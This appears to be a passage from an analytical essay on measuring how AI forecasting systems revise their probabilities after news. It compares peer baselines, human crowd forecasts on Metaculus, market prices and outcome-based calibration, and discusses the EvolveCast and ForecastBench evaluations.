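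Conversely, three systems may start with large but unrelated errors, so their forecasts show little correlation. If all three then believe the same false report, their revisions will contain the same mistake.

No published study appears to have measured how strongly AI systems' errors in revising forecasts correlate with one another. The closest evidence comes from another part of the FreeCiv experiment. Lee and colleagues asked each model for a probability, revealed one true fact about what happened later in the game and asked again. They used the replays in which that fact was true to determine the correct new probability. When the fact should have changed the probability by more than five percentage points, the models moved in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. They often moved by the wrong amount, but they did not consistently overreact or underreact. On average, their new forecasts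 were no more accurate than their old ones.

Most of the error was present before the models learned the fact. Their revised forecasts had an average squared error of 0.119, while a forecaster who knew the correct earlier probability and ignored the fact would have scored 0.015. Correlations between the models' forecasts would therefore mostly reflect their initial misjudgements of the game. The raw answers are public, so an evaluator could calculate the correlation between revision errors instead.

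Systems that normally differ can make the same error when they read the same material. In the simulated market of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), AI agents traded an asset while all reading the same commentary, which contradicted the asset's true value. The resulting mistakes were fully correlated, and adding agents made the price distortion worse. The design guaranteed the correlation, but an evaluator who puts the same articles in every prompt creates the same conditions. Systems that choose their own reading can also make the same mistake, as the four agents that missed the jump in March retail sales probably did.

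### Forecasts that systems copy

Systems can also agree because they copied the same forecast. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that many test questions come from prediction markets and have public forecasts that a model can look up or may have seen in training. For example, people had been betting since May 2023 on whether an AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. A system can match the market by copying its price, without forecasting anything itself.

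Copying hides differences in how systems respond to news. Suppose a market price rises by 0.80 in log-odds after an announcement. Three systems would revise by 0.20, 0.60 and 1.00 based on their own reading of the announcement. If each gives 75% of the weight to the market price and 25% to its own judgement, they revise by 0.65, 0.75 and 0.85. The first system's own judgement is a fifth as responsive as the third's, but its published revision is about three quarters as large. A fourth system that finds yesterday's price on an old web page will seem to underreact, even if it reads the announcement correctly.

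Copying isn't necessarily a mistake, because other forecasters may know something useful. In *Peer Effects in Macroeconomic Expectations*, Dräger, Gründler and Potrafke (2025) ran an experiment with economists in 135 countries during the 2022 rise in inflation. They told some of the economists the average inflation forecast of experts in the same region. Each extra percentage point in that average raised an economist's own forecast by about 0.17 percentage points. About 40% of the effect remained three months later, and the economists who received the information made smaller forecast errors.

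Other people's forecasts can also distract forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* cites a 2011 experiment in which social influence made people's estimates more alike without making them more accurate. *Peer influence in macroeconomic predictions* (2025) found that economists surveyed by Bloomberg overreacted to their peers' past errors and underreacted to their own.

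Language models may follow one another more readily than people do. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, had 13 models recommend songs based on their titles and lyrics. Some agents could see how many recommendations each song had. When the songs appeared in order of popularity, the first 30 agents' choices predicted later choices better than the songs' appeal to agents who saw no counts did, for all 13 models. Most models moved further from their independent choices than people had in a similar experiment, but more capable models were less susceptible, and GPT-5 was close to the human level. Recommending a song is a matter of taste, so the effect on forecasts could be smaller.

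If AI forecasters read one another's published forecasts, leaving a system out of its own peer mean no longer keeps its revision out of the baseline. Suppose a system revises by 1.0 and its peers would have revised by 0.4 without seeing its forecast. If the peers average its revision equally with their own, they revise by 0.7, and the gap falls from 0.6 to 0.3.

### Training systems to match their peers

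Rewarding a system for staying close to its peer baseline would teach it to predict how other systems respond to news rather than to work out what the news implies. A developer might still do this because the baseline is available immediately, before outcomes are known.

Suppose the ideal revision is 1.2 and three systems revise by 1.2, 0.6 and 0. Their peer baselines are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. If a round of training moves each system halfway to its baseline, they will revise by 0.75, 0.60 and 0.45. After another round, they will revise by 0.64, 0.60 and 0.56. They are converging on their original average of 0.6, which is half the ideal revision. The first system now revises by about half as much as it should, yet the evaluator finds almost no gap between any system and its baseline. Three systems that never revised would get a perfect reward because each would match its baseline exactly.

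Selection can have the same effect without any training on the baseline. A developer who tests twenty versions of a system and keeps the one with the smallest gaps from the baseline is favouring agreement with peers over accuracy.

Ordinary training can also make errors more alike. Begin and colleagues compared versions of the Tulu 3 models before and after preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the kinds of answers evaluators preferred. The error correlation between runs of the same model rose from 0.56 to 0.80 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.47 to 0.75 for the 70-billion-parameter model. The larger model's accuracy also rose, from 68% to 78%, so a rise in correlation doesn't mean that a model has become worse. Because the experiment measured correlation between runs of the same model, it doesn't show that different companies' models converge.

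A developer can avoid the problem by training on outcomes or exact answers and using the peer baseline only to decide which revisions to examine more closely.

### Ways to find a shared error

Adding an unusual model to a group can improve the combined forecast more than adding another accurate one. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same research on 113 questions. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 made similar forecasts, while Grok 4 and a model trained specifically on forecasting questions differed more. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate, but excluding it from the best combination of five forecasts lowered the score by 1.7 points on a scale where 100 is perfect. Excluding GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1.

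Open-weight models may also make useful peers. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), AI models judged which of two responses was better. The average error correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies, but the correlation was only 0.07 between a leading model and an open-weight one. Some of that independence may come from weaker models making more random mistakes, which would add noise to a peer baseline.

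An evaluator can also vary the documents, giving each run a different news outlet's account of the same event so that a misleading headline affects only some runs. But neither kind of variation removes an error that all available models make, such as setting the upper end of a forecast's range too low.

**Hiding market prices.** An evaluator who supplies the documents can remove market prices and crowd forecasts from them, including those quoted in news articles. This prevents copying during the test, although a model may still have learned an old forecast from its training data. To measure how much a system normally copies, the evaluator can include the real price in some runs and an altered one in others, as with the altered inflation estimates.

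Paleka and colleagues suggest instead showing every system the market price and measuring how much each system improves on it. This is a better test of whether a system is useful to someone who can already see the price, but hiding the price better shows how the system responds to news. With the price hidden, systems can still misread an article in the same way.

The evaluator can mix questions from simulated worlds with real ones and calculate the ideal revision for each simulated question. Suppose the peers' average responsiveness on the simulated questions is 0.55, where 1 is ideal. If a system is 1.27 times as responsive as its peers on real news, its responsiveness is about 0.70. The system then appears to underreact, although a comparison with its peers alone would suggest that it overreacts.

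This calculation assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the peers respond to real news as they do to simulated news. People in the share-price experiment underreacted or overreacted to the same signal depending on the question, and the models in the FreeCiv experiment made different errors on different groups of questions. The simulated questions should therefore resemble the real ones as closely as possible. The evaluator also has to give the systems enough information to work out the correct probabilities. Lee and colleagues calculated these from the complete state of each game, but the models saw only a written summary, so some of the models' errors may have been unavoidable.

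**Checking outcomes.** Of these checks, only comparing forecasts with outcomes can reveal a shared error in responses to real news without assuming that some other test is representative, but it requires many events. Suppose good news consistently leaves every system's forecast 10 percentage points too high. A yes-or-no outcome can have a standard deviation of up to 50 points, so the average error over 100 separate events can have a standard error of up to 5 points, which is just small enough to detect the bias. As in the dock-strike example, adding more systems wouldn't help. If every system relies on a false rumour once, the outcome of that question isn't enough to determine whether they gave the rumour too much weight or were unlucky.

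## Human forecasters as the baseline for AI revisions

People might not make a mistake that every available AI system makes, so an evaluator could use human revisions as the baseline instead. Yuan and colleagues did this in EvolveCast, which they published in September 2025 and later revised. They used Metaculus' community forecast, a single figure the website calculates from its users' forecasts on a question.

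### How EvolveCast works

Yuan and colleagues used the dates of comments on Metaculus questions to find out when news had reached forecasters. They then searched Google for matching articles, which gave them 1,613 pairs of a question and a news item. For each pair, they recorded the crowd's forecast at two dates and used the difference as the reference.

They also asked each model for two forecasts, one without the news and one with it. Both prompts included the question's title, a date, and a statement that the model had no access to later updates. The second added a short news excerpt. The model rated the event from 1 ("extremely unlikely") to 10 ("almost certain"), and the researchers converted the rating to a scale from 0 to 1. In a separate test, they had the model answer yes or no and calculated an internal probability from how likely it was to produce each word.

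The researchers classified every change as up, down or flat, and counted how often the model's label matched the crowd's. To compare the sizes of the changes, they mainly used the average squared difference between the model's change and the crowd's.

The six tested models had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, so the results don't describe current leading systems. Three were ordinary Qwen and Llama models, and the other three were versions that DeepSeek had trained to reason before answering. The table shows how often the direction matched.

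| Underlying model | Ordinary, stated probability | Ordinary, internal probability | Reasoning, stated probability | Reasoning, internal probability | Reasoning, stated, with all earlier news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 24% | 23% | 25% | 25% | 26% |
| Qwen 7B | 26% | 25% | 35% | 34% | 32% |
| Llama 8B | 22% | 21% | 34% | 33% | 30% |

Choosing one of the three labels at random would match the crowd 33% of the time, so even the best models did little better than guessing.

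For the last column, the researchers gave the models all the news items between the two dates, in order, instead of only the latest. The two larger models then matched the crowd less often, and the squared difference grew for all three. The larger models also became more likely to change their forecasts when the crowd had not changed its own.

The scores improved when the researchers asked only whether the news should move the forecast up, down or not at all, instead of asking for probabilities. The best model then matched the crowd 49% of the time. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the excerpts contained useful information, which the models struggled to turn into numbers. But the two larger models strongly favoured "still" (no change) in this test. A model that always gave that answer would match the crowd whenever the crowd's forecast didn't change, so 49% is hard to interpret without knowing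 how often that happened.

### Is the crowd's change a good standard?

Yuan and colleagues argue that the change in the crowd's forecast is a proxy for rational updating, and that comparing a forecaster's revision with it is fairer than scoring against the outcome. Suppose good evidence justifies moving from 40% to 55%, but the event doesn't happen. The forecaster's Brier score worsens from 0.16 to 0.30 even though the revision was correct. If the crowd made the same revision, the comparison would show no error.

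This argument is strong for a single question but weaker for a thousand, because luck evens out over many outcomes and the correct probability has the best expected Brier score. A crowd's habitual errors remain however many questions the evaluator adds. If the crowd usually moves only 60% as far as it should, a model that updates perfectly will seem to overreact by two thirds.

Some evidence suggests that the Metaculus crowd updates sensibly. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* applied Augenblick and Rabin's test to the second half of the life of 5,335 questions. The test assumes that a Bayesian's forecasts move only as much as her uncertainty falls. Average movement was 0.0238 and average uncertainty reduction was 0.0191, and the test could not reject the hypothesis that the crowd was Bayesian.

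But the analysis tested each question separately and averaged the p-values, and a single question contains far too little movement for the test to detect much. Augenblick and Rabin recommend a total movement of at least 3. The data also mix probabilities with forecasts of quantities, and for quantities the test needs additional information about uncertainty. The figures therefore don't establish either that the crowd updated rationally or that it moved 25% too much.

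Individual forecasters are probably a worse standard. Augenblick and Rabin studied more than three thousand people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events and found 20% more movement than uncertainty reduction in their forecasts.

### What else moves the crowd

Even if every member of the crowd updates perfectly, the change in the community forecast may not be the right response to the news item that the model saw. Metaculus users can read the full question, its background and any number of articles, while the models in EvolveCast saw a title and an excerpt. Giving the models all the earlier items narrowed this information gap without improving their match with the crowd, but those items were still excerpts, and small models often handle long prompts badly.

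The community forecast also responds late to news. According to Metaculus' *FAQ*, it is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, and it changes substantially only after roughly the square root of the number of forecasters have made new forecasts. Suppose 100 people are at 40% and the news justifies 60%. If only five have updated by the second date, the community forecast is still 40%. A model that correctly moves to 60% is then scored as wrong on direction, because the community forecast is labeled "still".

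The community forecast can also change when nobody has changed their mind. In an example on the same page, Alex forecasts 80% and Bailey 60%, so the community forecast is 70%. Cedar joins at 20%, which lowers it to 60%. Bailey then withdraws, and it falls to 50%. EvolveCast would count two downward revisions, although none of the three people revised their forecast.

*Kairosis* (Hassoun, MacKay and Powell, 2025) offers a partial remedy. It estimates when the distribution of forecasts last changed and gives more weight to forecasts made since then. On 650 Metaculus questions, this lowered the Brier score of the median forecast from 0.143 to 0.137, while discarding the oldest 80% of forecasts didn't lower it. However, the method follows the crowd even when the crowd is wrong, and the paper shows cases in which an uncertain crowd made exaggerated movements, perhaps because it overreacted. An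 evaluator who can identify individual users can more simply average the revisions of people who forecast both before and after the news, but the data in *Kairosis* don't identify users.

The crowd's forecast also moves as a deadline approaches, and *Rational predictions often update predictably* (2023) points out that a long drift in one direction can be rational. If the forecast is drifting down and mildly good news only partly offsets the fall, the crowd's label is "down", and a model that raises its forecast in response to the news gets no credit.

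Articles and comments can appear later than the news they discuss. *Track or Follow?* (2026) compared 2,709 news items about company earnings with the official filings and found that 72% appeared after the filing, typically about half an hour later. By then, most of the associated share price movement had happened. Half an hour hardly matters for Metaculus, but a comment there can appear days after the news, so an evaluator should start the window at the first public disclosure.

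### Why the direction scores are so low

EvolveCast's summary says that models often revise in the right direction but by far too little. The results support neither claim well. The direction matched in at most 35% of cases when the researchers calculated it from probabilities. The squared difference between a model's change and the crowd's can't distinguish underreaction from overreaction. If the crowd rises by 10 points, a model that doesn't move and one that rises by 20 both have a squared difference of 0.01. Jhang likewise notes that the main results don't directly compare the size of the models' changes with the crowd's.

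The scoring rules probably explain part of the low match. For stated probabilities, any change above zero counts as movement, so the crowd counts as "up" when it goes from 42% to 43%. A model that answers in whole numbers from 1 to 10 can't express so small a change. It also can't express large changes near the ends of the scale. If evidence lowers the right forecast from 8% to 2%, a change of 1.45 in log-odds, a model may answer 1 both times. For internal probabilities, the researchers ignored changes of up to five points, but the match was no better. The models also had only 1,024 tokens to reason and state a probability, and an answer in the wrong format received the lowest possible score.

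The sizes of the crowd's changes may also be unreliable, because Yuan and colleagues rescaled the crowd's figures before the comparison. The average squared difference was between 0.023 and 0.027 for every model and both kinds of probability. Since it hardly depends on the model, most of it probably comes from the crowd's own changes, which would then typically be around 16 points, a lot for one news item. In the analysis of 5,335 Metaculus questions, the squared changes over the whole second half of a question's life added up to only 0.024 on average. The EvolveCast questions may have been unusually volatile, or the two dates far apart, but the rescaling could also have stretched the crowd's changes, which would make the models seem to underreact.

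Models do much better when the direction of the evidence is clear, as Lee and colleagues' models did in the simulated game. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026), a model assessed patients' risk before and after researchers altered the patients' respiratory measurements. When the measurements got worse, the model raised its estimate in at least 97% of cases, by an average of 16 points for subtle changes and 45 for strong ones. These tasks are easier than interpreting a headline, and the studies used different models, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the low match in EvolveCast is due to using the crowd as the baseline.

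Wording may account for some of the rest, since much of the news reports what someone said. Jhang presented the same facts either as something the model had learned or as something that "someone said". The second version reduced the movement by 2 to 9 percentage points in 13 of 15 set-ups, and in several of them it made moves in the wrong direction more common.

### Tests on larger models

No published study appears to have repeated EvolveCast's comparison with leading systems, but the design of *TimeSeek* (2026) would allow it. Ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, forecast 150 prediction markets at five dates each, both with and without web search. They did not see the market price. This gives 600 revisions per model in each condition, which an evaluator could compare with the price changes between the same dates, on the same scale. Models without search can't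 find new articles, so their revisions come from noise and perhaps from the later date. Subtracting these from the revisions made with search would isolate the response to what the model found.

Leading models may also revise less than markets because their forecasts avoid extremes. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) gave models market data and news. For events that went on to happen, forecasts from GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were generally more cautious than the market's. If a market goes from 60% to 90% and a cautious model goes from 60% to 80%, the model's revision in log-odds is only 55% as large. But the study did not measure revisions, and the data given to the models included market prices.

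Giving a model the crowd's forecast doesn't always help. In EvolveCast, adding it to the prompt produced no measurable improvement. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026), which studied markets about the words companies would use, prompted the model to treat the market price as a starting forecast and revise it in light of the evidence. The resulting method beat the price, and it worked better than merely including the price in the prompt. An evaluator who supplies a starting forecast should therefore explicitly ask the model to revise it.

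### Experts and market prices as peers

A general crowd is cheap and covers many questions, but it may not be the best available group of forecasters. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) analysed more than 400,000 forecasts from a four-year tournament, made by people who couldn't see one another's forecasts. The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small updates. Less skilled forecasters tended to repeat their earlier forecast or to make rare, large revisions.

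The baseline depends on which forecasters the evaluator chooses. People who make rare, large revisions, such as professionals who postpone small changes to their inflation forecasts, can seem to ignore news and then overreact. The evaluator should therefore also compare total revisions over a longer period. Training an AI system to make small updates just because good forecasters do would be a mistake. Atanasov and colleagues found that people who made small updates owed their advantage to better initial forecasts, and a system whose initial forecast is poor needs a large revision.

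Experts are most useful when interpreting the news requires special knowledge, such as a ruling on a technical point of law. An evaluator can also give them the same documents as the AI systems and ask for a forecast before and after they read them. This removes the lag, the extra reading and the changes in who is forecasting, none of which an evaluator can control on Metaculus. But using experts costs much more, and an expert who has read the news can't repeat the test as if they hadn't.

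Market prices respond faster than a recency-weighted median, and traders lose money if they are wrong. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) uses market prices as the best available approximation of the true probability when it does not use outcomes. After removing very rapid fluctuations, Augenblick and Rabin found that prices for sports events on the betting exchange Betfair moved about as much as uncertainty fell.

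But market prices also have errors. Augenblick and colleagues found the same pattern in market prices as in their card experiment, with too much movement when signals are weak and too little when they are strong. Kargarzadeh (2026), in *Buy the Rumor, Sell the News*, studied 4.57 million articles about US stocks. After numerical news, such as earnings, prices kept drifting in the same direction for weeks, which suggests underreaction. After qualitative news, such as leadership changes, prices reversed their initial move. If prediction markets behave similarly, an AI system that responds correctly will seem, by comparison, to overreact to numerical news and underreact to qualitative news.

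An evaluator can't easily use a language model to correct these errors. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) found that models' readings of the day's news couldn't separate the part of a stock's move that would last from the part that would reverse.

Thinly traded markets are also a poor baseline because a single trade can move the price. Experts given a controlled set of documents are better for a small, careful test, while market prices are better for a large test on heavily traded questions. In either case, the AI systems shouldn't see the human forecasts, since they may copy them.

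### When AI systems are as good as the crowd

A human baseline is most informative about systems that are much worse than people. Suppose the errors in revisions have a standard deviation of 0.3 in log-odds for the crowd and 0.6 for a weak model. If the errors are independent, the model's error accounts for 80% of the variance in the gap between its revisions and the crowd's. The share falls to 50% for a system as good as the crowd, and to 31% for one with a standard deviation of 0.2. In that last case most of the variance comes from the crowd's error, and an evaluator who attributes the gap to the system will penalise it when it is right and the crowd is wrong.

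Leading AI systems are now close to the best human forecasters in accuracy, so a gap between an AI system's revision and the human crowd's should, on its own, count only as a disagreement to investigate, and the error could just as well be the crowd's. Human forecasters are still useful for comparison because their errors probably resemble an AI system's errors less than another AI system's would. That advantage will shrink if forecasters increasingly consult a language model before they answer. Metaculus excludes bots from the community forecast by default, but it can't exclude advice that people got from a language model.

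An evaluator can also use the crowd's revisions as an instrument, rather than as the baseline, when comparing two AI systems, just as one peer can correct for another's noise. The crowd's own responsiveness cancels, so a consistent lag or uniform rescaling in its revisions doesn't bias the estimate. Errors that the two AI systems share don't bias it either, provided that people don't make them too. The estimate will be wrong if either system copies the crowd, or if a false rumour shifts both human and AI forecasts. It also only compares the two systems, so both may still revise less than they should.

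## Combining peer comparison with outcomes

Peer comparisons and outcomes work better together than separately. Outcomes can show how far a whole peer group is from the ideal revision. Peer comparisons show how each system differs from the group, and they require far fewer events.

### The peers' average responsiveness

No published study appears to have combined them in this way for AI forecasters, so the calculation below is original. For each resolved event, the evaluator takes the peers' average starting forecast and average revision, both in log-odds. A logistic regression, the standard way to fit probabilities to yes-or-no outcomes, then estimates:

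log-odds of the outcome = a + c × average starting forecast + k × average revision

If the peers make the ideal revision, k is 1. A k above 1 means they underreact, and a k below 1 means they overreact. If k is 1.82, a is 0 and c is 1, then when the peers go from 40% to 50%, the event happens about 58% of the time. They should have gone to about 58%, which is 1.82 times as far in log-odds. Their average responsiveness is 1/1.82, or 0.55.

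The slope of a system's revisions against its peers' gives its relative responsiveness, which was 1.27 in the earlier example. Dividing by k converts this to absolute responsiveness:

1.27 / 1.82 = 0.70

The system therefore underreacts, though less than its peers do.

The regression includes the starting forecast separately because a regression on the final forecast alone would not distinguish an overcautious starting forecast from an inadequate revision. If the peers start too close to 50% but respond correctly to news, c will be above 1 and k will still be 1.

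The estimate of k is much less precise than the slope. Suppose the ideal revisions have a variance of 1, and the outcomes are on average as uncertain as an event with a 72% chance. With 100 separate events, k has a standard error of about 0.41. An estimate of 1.82 then has a 95% confidence interval from 1.0 to 2.6, so the system's responsiveness could be from about 0.5 to 1.25. With 400 events, the range for responsiveness narrows to between 0.57 and 0.90. But if the evaluator compares every system with the same peers, an error in k changes all the results by the same factor and doesn't affect their order.

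Developers replace their models too quickly for most peer groups to build up 400 resolved events. An evaluator could keep a fixed panel of open-weight models, which developers can't withdraw once people have downloaded them. The evaluator would estimate k from the panel's old forecasts, and would then need only a few recent events to measure a new system's slope against the panel. This works as long as the panel responds to recent news as it did to older news, which the evaluator should check as more questions resolve.

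### What can distort k

The conversion assumes that all the systems received the same evidence. If each has private clues, k can be above 1 even when none of them underreacts. In the earlier example of three economists, the ideal revision averaged 0.4 points across the individuals and was 0.67 points for someone who saw every clue, so the equivalent of k is 1.67.

Poor starting forecasts make the estimate of k too small. If the right starting log-odds typically differ by 1 from what the peers' forecasts imply, a true k of 1.82 will be estimated at roughly 1.6. The system's responsiveness will then seem to be 0.8 instead of 0.7.

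Random noise in the peers' revisions matters less here because it affects both the slope and k, and the evaluator divides one by the other. With one run per peer, noise reduced the slope in the earlier example from 1.27 to 0.90. It also reduces k from 1.82 to about 1.23, and 0.90/1.23 is 0.73, close to the correct 0.70. This requires using the same peer averages for both estimates, without correcting either for noise. The starting forecast in the regression should also come from different runs than the starting forecast used to calculate the revision, or the same random error will appear in both.

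False reports that mislead every system are a bigger problem. In the earlier example, shared errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 lowered the slope to 1.15. They also lower k to about 0.93. The peers respond too little to real news and also respond to false reports, and these two mistakes roughly offset each other in k, so the peers seem to revise by about the right amount. The system's responsiveness is then calculated as 1.24, although its response to real news is still only 0.70.

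### How many questions a comparison needs

Comparing systems on shared questions is more precise because both are scored against the same chance outcomes. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and system A forecasts 80% while system B forecasts 70%. If the event happens, A's Brier score is 0.04 and B's is 0.09, so A does better by 0.05. If it doesn't, A scores 0.64 and B scores 0.49, so A does worse by 0.15. On average, A's score is worse by 0.3 × 0.15 − 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.01.

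The difference on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.092, about nine times that average. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, the evaluator needs:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.092² / 0.01² ≈ 660 questions

If the systems answer different questions, the evaluator needs about 8,600 for each. To see why, let o be the outcome, either 0 or 1, and subtract one Brier score from the other:

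(A − o)² − (B − o)² = A² − B² − 2o(A − B)

The o² in each score cancels, so the outcome affects the difference only in proportion to how much the systems disagree. Here it changes the difference by 0.2, compared with 0.6 for A's own score and 0.4 for B's.

Subtracting a third forecaster's score can recover some of this benefit when the systems answer different questions. In one case in the table, the evaluator subtracts the score of a market that is always at 65%.

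| Comparison | Standard deviation | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Same questions | 0.092 | 660 |
| Different questions, minus the market's score | 0.145 | 1,650 for each system |
| Different questions, raw scores | 0.330 | 8,600 for each system |

Small differences between forecasters can take many questions to detect. In a spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on 99 questions. The bots scored an average of 1.25 points lower per question, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.87 points lower to 2.37 points higher. That interval implies a standard deviation of about 18 points in the per-question score difference. With that much variation, an evaluator would need roughly 1,650 shared questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 1.25 points.

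Comparing two systems' revisions directly takes far fewer events than comparing their accuracy. Suppose both systems correctly start at 50%, and one has a responsiveness of 0.7 and the other 0.55. Even without noise, it would take about 300 resolved events for Brier scores to show that the first is more accurate. With 25 runs per system, the slope of one system's revisions against the other's could reveal the difference in responsiveness after about fifteen events, before any of them resolve. But the slope can't show which system is more accurate, because it would be the same if the more responsive system were making the larger mistake.

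### ForecastBench's difficulty adjustment

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that compares AI systems with people on questions about the future. It now runs every two weeks with 500 questions. Half are "market questions" from platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus, and half are "dataset questions" that software generates from sources such as share prices and conflict records. Systems join at different times and answer different questions, so the scores have to account for question difficulty.

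In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger describe a two-way fixed-effects model for dataset questions. It has the same form as the fixed-effects model for revisions, with Brier scores in place of revisions and questions in place of events. It can compare two forecasters who have no questions in common if a third forecaster has answered some of each one's questions. Suppose superforecasters score 0.10 and an old model scores 0.14 on one set of questions. On a later set, the old model scores 0.20 and a new model scores 0.15. The superforecasters beat the old model by 0.04 and the new model beats it by 0.05, so the new model's estimated score is 0.01 better than the superforecasters'.

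This assumes that the old model's ability hasn't changed. If its score worsened by 0.02 only because its knowledge was out of date, the new model would get 0.02 too much credit. ForecastBench limits this problem by removing models from the difficulty estimates once they are more than a year past the end of their training data.

For market questions on the tournament leaderboard, the adjustment is simpler. A forecaster's adjusted score is its Brier score minus the Brier score of the market price on the day the forecast was due. An adjusted score below zero means the forecaster beat the market.

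ForecastBench then converts the scores to the Brier Index. As Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, explain, the formula is:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100

They describe the index as strictly proper, meaning that only honest forecasts maximise its expected value. But that isn't true for a single question, where the index depends only on the distance between the forecast and the outcome. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance would expect an index of 58 from forecasting 70% and an index of 70 from forecasting 100%. Training a system on this index one question at a time would therefore teach it to exaggerate. Training on the Brier score itself avoids the problem.

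*An IRT forecasting model* (Bo, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) uses item response theory, a method from educational testing, to estimate both how difficult each question is and how well it separates skilled forecasters from unskilled ones. Questions that separate them well get more weight. Skill estimates from the first three years of a geopolitical tournament predicted people's fourth-year Brier scores better than their earlier average Brier scores did. Similarly, an evaluator of belief updates could learn more from events to which systems respond differently than from events that barely change anyone's forecast.

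### The copier line

ForecastBench includes a market price in the prompt for tournament systems, usually from ten days before the forecast is due. Some systems rely on it heavily. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompts, and about a fifth of the forecasts matched the price exactly.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates the score a system would get by submitting that price unchanged. On August 11, 2026, this "copier line" was 70.93 on the Brier Index. The superforecasters scored 4.67 points above it and the best AI system, Cassi, scored 5.67 points above it, but 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard were at or below it.

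Dominus also tested each of 527 forecasters separately. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market and none were significantly more accurate. Cassi and the superforecasters beat the market before that correction. Dominus describes the 442 as worse than the price they had been given, but the test uses adjusted scores, which compare them with the price ten days later. That is a harder standard because the later price reflects news from those ten days, and it had a Brier score of 0.0767, against 0.0843 for the price in the prompt.

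If an evaluator treats the market price in the prompt as a starting forecast, the copier line is the score for never revising it, and a system scores above the line when its revisions improve its accuracy on average. The market score is therefore the part of ForecastBench closest to a test of revisions, but it can't show whether the revisions are the right size. Suppose the price is 60% and the right forecast is 70%. Forecasts of 65% and 75% have the same expected Brier score, although 65% moves half as far as it should and 75% moves 1.5 times as far. A forecast of 80% has the same expected score as copying the price.

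An evaluator could calculate the missing measure from the public data by treating each system's departure from the price as its revision, using the other systems' departures as the peer baseline, and taking k from the outcomes. The main difficulty is that a system may have looked up a newer price or never started from the old one. ForecastBench doesn't otherwise record how a forecast on a market question changes, since each system submits only one. *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, also lists updating on new information among the abilities the benchmark doesn't test.

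ForecastBench gives some of its own models the same questions with and without the market price. Dominus examined 2,916 of these matched pairs, in which question difficulty cancels exactly. The models' median index was 51.5 without the price, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. They would have scored higher by copying the price, so their departures from it made them less accurate on average.

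Like subtracting a peer average from a revision, the difficulty adjustment has the weakness of assuming a slope of 1. Dominus found that when the market's Brier score rises by one unit, the average forecaster's rises by only 0.67. Forecasters therefore tend to do better relative to the market on questions where the market has a high Brier score, so the adjusted score partly depends on which questions they get. Correcting for the superforecasters' mix of questions would change their adjusted market score only slightly, from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

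The published index can also change while the forecasts stay the same. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although they made all their forecasts in July 2024. ForecastBench adds the average difficulty of all market questions before converting scores to the index, and this average had risen by 37%. An evaluator comparing two dates should use the adjusted scores rather than the index.

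### Metaculus' Peer score

Metaculus calculates a forecaster's Peer score by taking the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, subtracting the average of the other forecasters' logarithms, and multiplying by 100. The scores on each question add up to zero.

Since most Metaculus scores are averages over the life of a question, they reward prompt revisions. Suppose two people are at 40% on a ten-day question when news raises the right forecast to 70%. One moves to 70% immediately and the other waits three days. If the event happens, the first person scores 56 points more than the second on each of those three days, or 17 points more averaged over the ten days. If it doesn't happen, the first person's average is 21 points lower than the second's. The expected gain from revising promptly is 5.5 points.

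A high Peer score doesn't prove that someone revises well, because a good starting forecast also earns points. A forecaster can also get a positive score by copying the community forecast, which usually beats most of the people in it. Metaculus often hides the community forecast at the start of tournament questions to discourage copying.

Spot Peer scores use only the forecast at one moment, so they don't reward later revisions. Metaculus mainly uses these and head-to-head scores to compare bots with professionals.

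An evaluator could adapt the Peer score by comparing how much forecasters' scores improve between a forecast just before the news and one just after it. This still cancels some of the luck in the outcome. But forecasters with bad starting forecasts have more room to improve. If one goes from 40% to 70% and another from 65% to 70%, and the event happens, the first gains 56 points and the second gains 7. The measure is fairer when the evaluator gives all forecasters the same starting forecast.

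When forecasters answer different questions, adjusting scores for question difficulty measures skill better than comparing each forecaster with whoever else answered. Dominus cites simulations by ForecastBench's developers in which difficulty-adjusted Brier scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with true skill, compared with 0.81 for the Peer score and 0.64 for the ordinary Brier score.

### Where AI systems stand against experts

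In the latest Metaculus results, which Wilson published on December 1, 2026, the gap between bots and professionals was 0.26 points, the smallest so far. It was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 points in spring 2026. Individual professionals still have an advantage. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

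The Forecasting Research Institute reported in July that Cassi's system had become the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on ForecastBench's market questions. It also found seventeen AI entries ahead of the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions.

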